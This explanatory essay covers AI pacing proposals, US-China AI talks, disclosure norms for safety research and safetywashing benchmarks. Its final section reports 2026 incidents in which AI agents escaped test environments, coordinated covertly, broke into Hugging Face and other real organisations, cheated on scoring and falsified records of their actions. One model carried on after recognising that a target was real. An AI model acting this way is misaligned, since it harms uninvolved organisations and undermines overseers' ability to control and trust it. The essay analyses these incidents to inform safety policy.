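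Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed it, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but it would do little about an accident during testing, such as the one in July.

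Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead when it starts, so rivals have some reason to be suspicious even if Amodei is sincere.

China has the same reason on a larger scale. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead. Amodei's plan keeps restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and he insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing take the lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These conditions may be sensible for the US, but China would have to accept second place. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the risks reach everyone, but a plan built around a closed group of states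 will struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy. Amodei did include talks with China, but only as the most distant and difficult part of his plan.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law on 30 November. The most novel would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says the wait would initially be 60 to 90 days and an expert agency could extend it. Regulators could also block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, though Amodei did not specify the thresholds. He wanted compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation, because one company that refused could endanger everyone.

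Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is evidence that a company will hold back on its own, but the delay was short, and Anthropic described its voluntary measures as experiments. We can infer little from the delay about what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

Others wanted much more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and doubted that leading by example was worth speeding up the race. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. An American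 ban without a matching Chinese one would give the US the payoff of 10 in the table, unless the danger is large enough that holding back is the better choice regardless.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

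An incident channel is relatively easy to supply because it is mostly a coordination good. Neither government promised to slow anything down, and both benefit from being able to reach each other in an emergency, although each may be tempted to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be like telling the Soviet Union about locks on nuclear weapons. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed.

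Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier that day, Trump had said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

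The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This was the closest they came to mutual restraint. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

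An unwritten promise can still hold if neither side wants to break it. Few leaders would want a machine to start a war, so each state may keep this promise whatever the other does. Pressure to break it is likely to come from lower in the chain of command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders in wartime could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved without really deciding. A promise to slow the development of AI would be harder to keep, because both countries expect large gains from going ahead.

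### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the comparison with weapons misdirects policy. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that a model's safety depends on how and in what context people use it. A marketer and a thief might ask a model for the same persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish them. The thief's email becomes dangerous through a fraudulent link or attachment, which may never pass through the model but which an email filter or browser can check. A developer who made the model refuse all such requests would inconvenience many honest people and send the thief to another model. Narayanan and Kapoor compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse.

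*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops the policy side of the argument, predicting that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. It opposes non-proliferation, meaning limits on who may build or obtain powerful models. It argues that these limits would be very hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper and knowledge spreads. It also calls the approach brittle, because a society that relies on it may have prepared no other defence when a model leaks.

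Their objection about power is at least as important. If only a few licensed companies can build advanced AI, everyone else depends on them, and a flaw in one widely used model affects many people at once. Anyone who wants to control the technology also has a reason to seek control of the licensing authority. Enforcement may require governments to watch what people do with their own computers. Restraint could also benefit the leading companies by keeping competitors out, though its supporters often describe it as a cost to the companies.

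Narayanan and Kapoor would instead spend public money on society's ability to absorb shocks. Software developers and other defenders would get help adopting AI, researchers would get legal protection for studying AI products, and companies would have to report when their systems cause harm. Governments would also strengthen defences that are worth having regardless of AI, such as those against pandemics. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear, most of this money will still have been well spent, whereas a long ban would have denied people a useful technology.

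They also doubt that competition must reduce safety. Uber and Cruise both had serious accidents with their self-driving cars and later gave up on them, while the more careful Waymo moved ahead. Their situation resembled the second payoff table, where the risk to the builder is high enough to make caution the better choice. But it is obvious who is responsible for a self-driving car crash, and regulators can take the fleet off the road the next day, so the example is much less reassuring about accidents that are rare, enormous or hard to trace.

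A country that protects its own hospitals and power stations gets most of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to pay for resilience without waiting for a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor could make more of this advantage. Some of the benefits still reach other countries, as when a country repairs software that the whole world uses.

Restraint and resilience can also work together. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested in 2025 that governments use what she called adaptation buffers, the periods between a leading developer first reaching a dangerous capability and others being able to reproduce it cheaply. Society can use that time to prepare. Slowing the leading developers gives defenders more time before the capability first appears, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the buffer, because the developers behind may catch up while the leader waits.

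### When the attacker is the AI system

Most of these defences are meant to stop people from misusing AI. An email filter needs to stop a thief who is no cleverer than the people who designed it, and those people can improve it after each failure. A capable misaligned system might look for ways around many defences at once. It might also be running some of them, if hospitals and software companies use the same model for security. Resilience depends on surviving mistakes and learning from them, so it offers little protection if no one can recover from the first one.

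Some defences work regardless of who is attacking. A laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA can block a dangerous sequence whether a terrorist or an AI system placed the order. Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit AI systems through restricted permissions, monitoring and human approval. They would trust a system with important work only after it had performed well on less important work. They consider catastrophic misalignment a very speculative risk and expect signs of deception to appear early enough for engineers to deal with it. An obvious worry is that a system might behave well in trials because it recognises that it is being tested.

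Both sides can cite OpenAI's accident in July. The agents escaped an environment built to contain them, which counts against confidence in technical limits. Yet nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small, and the companies learned a great deal, which is how resilience should work. Amodei replied that the same behaviour in more capable agents could have been catastrophic.

By November, even Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, was more worried about losing control. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, VOA reported. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, because their approach assumes that people will keep making the important decisions. But companies that fear falling behind are already giving AI systems more of the work of building their successors. If competition puts companies that keep people in charge at a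 disadvantage, resilience also needs an agreement to hold back. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is one attempt to write such an agreement into law.

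## Whether safety research should be shared as openly as security research

AI safety research protects people only if it reaches the developers who need it. Security researchers have published their findings for decades, including detailed accounts of how to break into software. Whether AI safety researchers should be equally open depends on why publishing openly works in security.

### How security researchers publish a flaw

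Security researchers usually follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker prepares a patch to fix it. The two then publish the patch and a description of the flaw at about the same time. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes anyway after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If a patch comes out in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so users can install it first.

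A published description of a software flaw also tells attackers where to look, so it isn't obvious that publishing helps. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why it often does in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Software makers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Patches also spread quickly, because many programs update themselves and a website's owner can repair the site for every visitor at once. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

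A simple calculation shows how these reasons fit together. Let D be the damage attackers could do if they knew about the flaw and nobody had the patch. Let p be the chance that they would learn of it without publication, and s the share of users the patch protects. If the flaw stays secret and unpatched, the expected damage is pD. After publication, attackers can harm only the users without the patch, so the damage is (1 − s)D. Publishing therefore reduces the damage when

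s + p > 1

If p is 30% and s is 80%, publication cuts the expected damage from 30% of D to 20%. If the patch reaches only half of users, publication raises it from 30% to 50%.

Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation (2017) studied a private stockpile of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them within a year. In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15% to 20% for a much larger set of flaws in software such as web browsers. At those rates, publishing a flaw does less harm over a year than keeping it secret only if the patch protects more than 80% to 94% of users, although the chance of discovery grows the longer a flaw stays secret. So the case for disclosure depends mainly on how many users the patch protects. Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to disable computers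 in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

The calculation leaves out the option of patching a flaw quietly, without describing it. Quiet patching gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed. The calculation also leaves out the pressure that a disclosure deadline puts on software makers that are slow to fix flaws.

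### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019, OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from security research. Two critics, master's students at Brown University, built and published their own copy, partly to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them pointed out that security researchers often delay disclosing software flaws for only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several.

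Shevlane and Dafoe thought both camps should first check whether the comparison held. Their framework weighs how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Two factors determine the help to attackers:

- **Counterfactual possession** is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another. Scientists sometimes add that a rival group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse, because everyone could use it, and would have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make.
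- **Capacity to absorb and apply** is whether attackers will read and understand the research, how much else they need in order to use it, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge to attack. Someone who knows how a detector works, for example, may be able to evade it.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A scientific idea helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and a finished model helps those who can't afford to train one.

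The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people will look for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The following table applies these factors to a software flaw and two kinds of AI finding.

| | Software flaw | Method for making models follow instructions | Finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
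| Would attackers get it anyway? | Sometimes | Large developers would in time, small groups probably not | They may guess the general finding, but not the exact prompts |
| Can they use it? | Often, once attack code circulates | Only with a capable model to train | More easily if the report includes the prompts, though they still need laboratory skills |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Makers often miss their own flaws | Leading developers probably would | The developer might, governments might not |
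| Will more people seek solutions? | Mainly the maker | Yes, outsiders can look for weaknesses in the method | Yes, if the warning is credible |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a complete patch | The method itself partly solves the problem of unintended behaviour | Only partial ones, such as refusals and screening of DNA orders |
| Can it spread cheaply? | Yes, by automatic update | Each developer has to retrain its models | Quickly on a developer's own servers, but not to copies people have downloaded |

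A software flaw is a good candidate for publication once a patch exists. When researchers find a dangerous capability in an AI model, it makes sense to publish the general result and send the prompts that elicit it only to the developer and the relevant authorities. Defenders need to know that the danger exists, but few of them need instructions for reproducing it.

The instruction-following method fits the framework least well, because most of the people who would use it are neither attackers nor defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending the framework to accidents by substituting careless users for attackers. A careless developer who adopts the method will have a model that more often does what users mean, but the model will also be more helpful to a thief who rents it. Publication still looks worthwhile if only misuse and ordinary accidents are counted, but the method also makes AI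 more useful in general, which some people consider a danger in itself.

### Why the result may not hold for AI

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case they describe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which people can't easily give up.

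Software that detects AI-generored speech or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Researchers built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that others could study the threat. When they filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. Checking telephone calls for fake voices would also mean monitoring the calls. A company as large as Facebook employs researchers who might discover the relevant methods themselves, so publication would help it less than it would help a small group of criminals.

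Physical locks provide an earlier example of a flaw with no cheap patch. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible because the only complete solution was to replace the whole master-key system. In the calculation above, s would have stayed close to zero for years.

These are good reasons not to assume that the result from computer security holds for AI, but weaker reasons for keeping safety research secret, since Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research that people could misuse. Much safety research is more like a software patch than a software flaw. For example, a method for detecting whether a model conceals its abilities is of very little use to a fraudster. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress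 and outside scrutiny of laboratories.

It is harder to decide how openly to share research on safeguards against misuse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a newly reported jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to ignore its rules) for all users within hours. But the underlying weakness usually remains, and a slightly different prompt may still work. Outside researchers can help find such weaknesses, so developers have reason to publish how a safeguard works in general and how well it performed, while withholding details that would mainly help someone get around it.

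### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Publishing safety research can also spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. Safety-capability entanglement is the tendency of some safety work to make AI more capable, or to need capable systems in the first place. Blomquist and colleagues divide safety work as follows:

| Fairly easy to separate from capability | Closely tied to capability |
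|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
| Tests of safety properties | Evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident response and documentation | Improvements in reliability |
| Tools for auditing and explaining what AI systems do | Scalable oversight of work that people find hard to judge |
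| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Evaluation appears in both lists. Tools for explaining AI behaviour are in the first, yet Blomquist and colleagues say elsewhere that a better understanding of a model's inner workings could also lead to riskier applications. The lists are therefore a rough guide to particular projects, and aren't enough to decide whether a whole field should publish. For the entangled work, Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing general principles while protecting technical details, perhaps through a trusted intermediary, which would make the details a club good.

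#### The "Safetywashing" study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured one part of the entanglement. They collected the results of 26 chat models and 27 base models (which have not yet been trained to act as assistants) on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighted to best capture the differences between models. For the chat models, this score accounted for 71% of the variation in benchmark results.

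They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and 0% means that they are unrelated. A negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Some of the results for chat models were:

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
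| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| It gives responses people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

In the main part of the study, around half of the about two dozen safety measures largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

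The choice of measure could matter more than the subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One measure of calibration had a 20% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation because it also improves when a model gets more answers right.

Ren and colleagues show that more capable models often do better on safety tests, but not whether safety research makes models more capable, which someone deciding whether to publish needs to know. Their study is more directly useful to funders. They advise safety researchers to leave problems that shrink as models improve and work on those that persist or get worse. Companies will presumably pay for many of the improvements that solve the shrinking problems anyway.

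#### Later tests

The models in that study are now old, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench (2025)*, which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. The headline score was also a poor measure of judgement, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

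Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models, but it shrank to −0.16 among 40. They describe their analyses as exploratory. The weaker correlation in the larger sample is a good reason to distrust strong claims based on a few models.

The largest of these comparisons, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to test the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings on BBQ accuracy, a measure of bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure that companies report for recent commercial releases.

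The "around half" figure depends on the choice of models, benchmarks and scoring rules, so it would be a mistake to repeat it as a lasting fact about safety research. A funder that wants to support safety rather than capability has to check each project, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence by itself.

### Can safety research increase the danger?

Some critics argue that safety research can raise the total risk by making AI systems more attractive to deploy. One example is human-feedback training, a safety technique that also made chatbots more useful.

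Suppose a company would earn 10 by releasing a system, and an accident would cost the company 500 and everyone else 4,500. If the chance of an accident is 3%, the company's expected loss is 15, so it does not release the system. Safety research then reduces the chance to 1%. The company's expected loss falls to 5, so it releases the system and gains 5 on average. Everyone else now faces an expected loss of 45, which leaves the public worse off than before the release, even though the system is three times safer.

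The same thing can happen between states. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race, a 10% chance of an accident made it possible for both to hold back and get 60 each. If research reduces the chance to 7%, the expected loss falls from 25 to 17.5, and each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 22.5 each.

But if the two states are already racing when the chance is 10%, the same research raises each state's payoff from 15 to 22.5. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone is holding back because of the danger the research reduces. In 2026 some developers did delay their work for safety reasons, so the worry has some basis. But most deployment goes ahead anyway, and stopping safety research would leave those systems more dangerous.

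Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of human-feedback training, gave a related defence in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that developers would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that, without the technique, people would have underestimated AI for longer and the eventual change would have been more abrupt. He was defending his own work, and his claims can't be tested, but the technique was simple enough that other researchers would probably have found something similar.

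I think the best reply is that the company releases the system at a 1% risk because it ignores the 4,500 that others would lose. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would wait until the risk fell below 0.2%, and further safety research would then benefit everyone. The harm comes from an externality, and the remedy is liability or regulation. Until then, the choice of research matters. Removing frequent, minor faults may encourage companies to trust a system with important tasks while its rare, catastrophic faults remain, whereas research that measures the catastrophic risk can give them a reason to wait.

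### What rivals could work on together

States have another reason to be careful about sharing, because a finding may help a rival more than it helps them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of work for four risks of joint research: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do deliberate harm.

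| Area | Example | Could it advance capabilities? | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Mostly not | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a rival may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Very little, because protocols mostly record existing knowledge | Countries may promote standards that favour their own companies |
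| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Yes, because the same equipment can serve other research | A rival may misuse the computers or tamper with them |
| Evaluation | Joint tests for dangerous capabilities | Indirectly, because ways of getting a model's best performance can also improve it | Tests of cyberattack skills may reveal secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, but did not rule out the others. Cooperation also adds the most in verification, since neither side will trust a tool that the other built alone. Following the example of computer security, publishing the tool's code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it would reduce the risk of hidden tampering.

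The ranking compares only the risks of cooperation, so it doesn't show which area would reduce the danger from AI most. Agreeing on the definition of an incident is easy partly because it requires little of anyone. Testing dangerous capabilities together is harder but could be far more valuable. The exchange of good testing practice that the US Treasury secretary expected in November 2026 could start with procedures and leave out the prompts and techniques that reveal a model's full capabilities.

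Governments could build on existing collaboration between researchers. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have collaborated more with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most American papers have no foreign co-authors.

### OpenAI's promise and what laboratories publish

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. At the time, this included publishing most of its research. OpenAI expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, but it also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

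OpenAI began to publish less in 2019, starting with GPT-2. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, and gave competition as a reason alongside safety. In 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, although outside safety researchers would have liked to study it. In its Charter, OpenAI had said it expected to publish less for safety reasons, but had not mentioned protecting its products.

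The promise to share safety research has been kept better. OpenAI and its rivals publish safety papers and reports on their tests of new models, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, but did share safety research. This is a sensible policy given how much the two overlap, though the company has to decide which category a project belongs in. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers shows how commercial interests can affect such decisions.

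Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much safety research it has kept to itself, so counting published papers can't show whether it has kept its promise. The Paris signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since promised to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations. Much will depend on who decides what is sensitive. In computer security, outsiders often find flaws and can publish them after 90 days even if the software's maker objects. Disclosure schemes for AI flaws could give outsiders similar leverage, but when a developer discovers dangerous behaviour in a model it hasn't released, outsiders may not know there is anything to disclose.

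## Where preventing misaligned AI differs from defending computers

Most computer security protects a system from people who want to break into it, while work on misaligned AI tries to stop the system itself from doing harm. The two overlapped in 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. These security breaches were also failures of the developers' own products.

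### The incidents of 2026

The July test that OpenAI's agents escaped was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, after reaching the internet, the agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and then into Hugging Face. They then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, where a security alert on 19 July finally led staff to the cause.

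Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

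Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden code by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject a code obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's scoring program didn't make the check they expected, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

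The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. These findings are fairly rough, because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that they call unreliable.

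OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, its models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment.

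| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
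| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later wrote that its testing before release had not led it to expect "misalignment of this severity". The later description seems more accurate, at least for the model that carried on after recognising a real target. A faulty test environment can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

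Much of the burden fell on organisations that had no part in the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and called in outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff had to use a freely downloadable model instead.

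OpenAI also bore some of the burden by pausing some of its training and moving staff to security and safety work. But the damage to Hugging Face was an externality in the strict sense, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's choice to run the tests.

### Five points of comparison

| | Defending computers | Preventing misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the threat come from? | Mostly outsiders, such as a thief after a bank's customer list | The product itself, such as an agent that attacks another company to pass a test |
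| Does anyone notice a failure? | Often, though sometimes months later | Perhaps not, because cheating can look like good work |
| Can people repair the damage? | Usually, by replacing passwords and rebuilding machines | So far, but perhaps not if a much more capable system escaped control |
| Can they test a fix? | Yes, by repeating the attack on the repaired software | Partly, because a model may behave differently in a test |
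| Who suffers if someone doesn't adopt it? | Mainly that organisation and its customers, as with the hospitals that WannaCry disabled | Potentially everyone, including people who have never used AI |

A misaligned agent is more like a dishonest employee than a burglar, since it starts with access that its developer gave it. The developer has more control over the agent than a bank has over a burglar. OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning, shut them down and change how it trains their successors. But a developer can't protect itself by keeping its agents out, as a bank does with burglars, because it wants them inside doing useful work. Deterrence is also harder. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and it is hard to see what threat of punishment would discourage a system that is trying to complete a task.

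#### Noticing a failure

Ordinary security failures can also go unnoticed for a long time. Hugging Face detected its intruders itself, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for about three months. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

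With misaligned AI, a failure can also look like a success, whereas a stolen database doesn't improve a security team's performance figures. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package, but the agent found a way to copy the original instead and received a high score. OpenAI later found that this kind of elaborate cheating had become more common during the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and that the training had reinforced it.

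Someone also has to act on what they notice. One team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May. A monitoring tool flagged more activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Many companies have missed ordinary intrusions in a similar way.

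#### Gradual and irreversible failure

Companies tolerate many security failures because the losses are small and steady. In a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a former consultant described firms that lose a little money to fraud every year and would like to lose less, but still turn down the elaborate protections their experts recommend. A hundredfold increase in losses would bankrupt such a firm, but it has good reason not to expect one.

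Suppose one firm loses 1% of its value to fraud each year, while another has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. The average annual loss is the same. The first firm can see whether a new precaution is working and adjust it. The second will probably see no losses for decades, whether or not its precautions work, and has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 years.

The incidents of 2026 resemble the first firm's case. Nobody can make stolen data secret again, but Hugging Face could replace its credentials and OpenAI could lock away the model. An irreversible failure would require a system capable enough to copy itself beyond its developer's control, or to disable the people and tools that could stop it. Anthropic saw no attempt by its models to copy themselves out of its systems. The case for expecting irreversible failures therefore still depends on arguments about more capable systems,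 not on past disasters.

#### Testing a fix

A programmer who fixes a software flaw can rerun the old attack against the new version as often as necessary. An AI developer can do something similar with known kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic, for example, has added a test in which the environment is misconfigured and the task has no legitimate solution, roughly the situation in which its models failed.

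It is harder to show that a system will behave well in situations nobody has thought of. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 consecutive runs without a failure. That is feasible, but the result only holds if the test runs resemble real use. Mythos 5 reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and its conclusion affected its behavior. A model that is more careful when it suspects it is being tested could pass all 3,000 runs and still be dangerous in real use. And no one can safely run even one full trial of whether a system would seize control if it had the chance.

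### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

The last row of the table, on who suffers, matters most for public funding. Discovering a safety method is a best-shot good, but using it is closer to a weakest-link good, because a single developer that doesn't use it may cause a disaster that affects everyone.

Suppose ten teams are looking for a method and each has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Suppose also that each of ten developers is 90% likely to adopt the method once it exists. The chance that all ten adopt it is only 35%, so the chance that the method exists and everyone uses it is 31%. The table shows how much two kinds of improvement would help in this case and in one where the research problem is much harder.

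| Each team's chance of finding the method | Chance that it exists and all ten use it | If discovery were certain | If each developer were 99% likely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 35% | 81% |
| 2% | 6% | 35% | 17% |

Almost all the room for improvement in the first row is in adoption, but research is the better investment in the second. People who think alignment is a hard scientific problem therefore have reason to fund research, while those who think the main methods already exist have more reason to favour rules about using them.

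#### Ten developers

The chance of a disaster also depends on how careful each developer is. If developer i has a chance pᵢ of causing a disaster and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

| Risk at each developer | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1% at all ten | 9.6% |
| 0.1% at nine, 5% at one | 5.9% |
| 0.1% at all ten | 1.0% |

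In the second case, most of the danger comes from one careless developer. If the other nine eliminated their risk, the total would fall only from 5.9% to 5%. If the careless developer reduced its risk to 1%, the total would fall to 1.9%.

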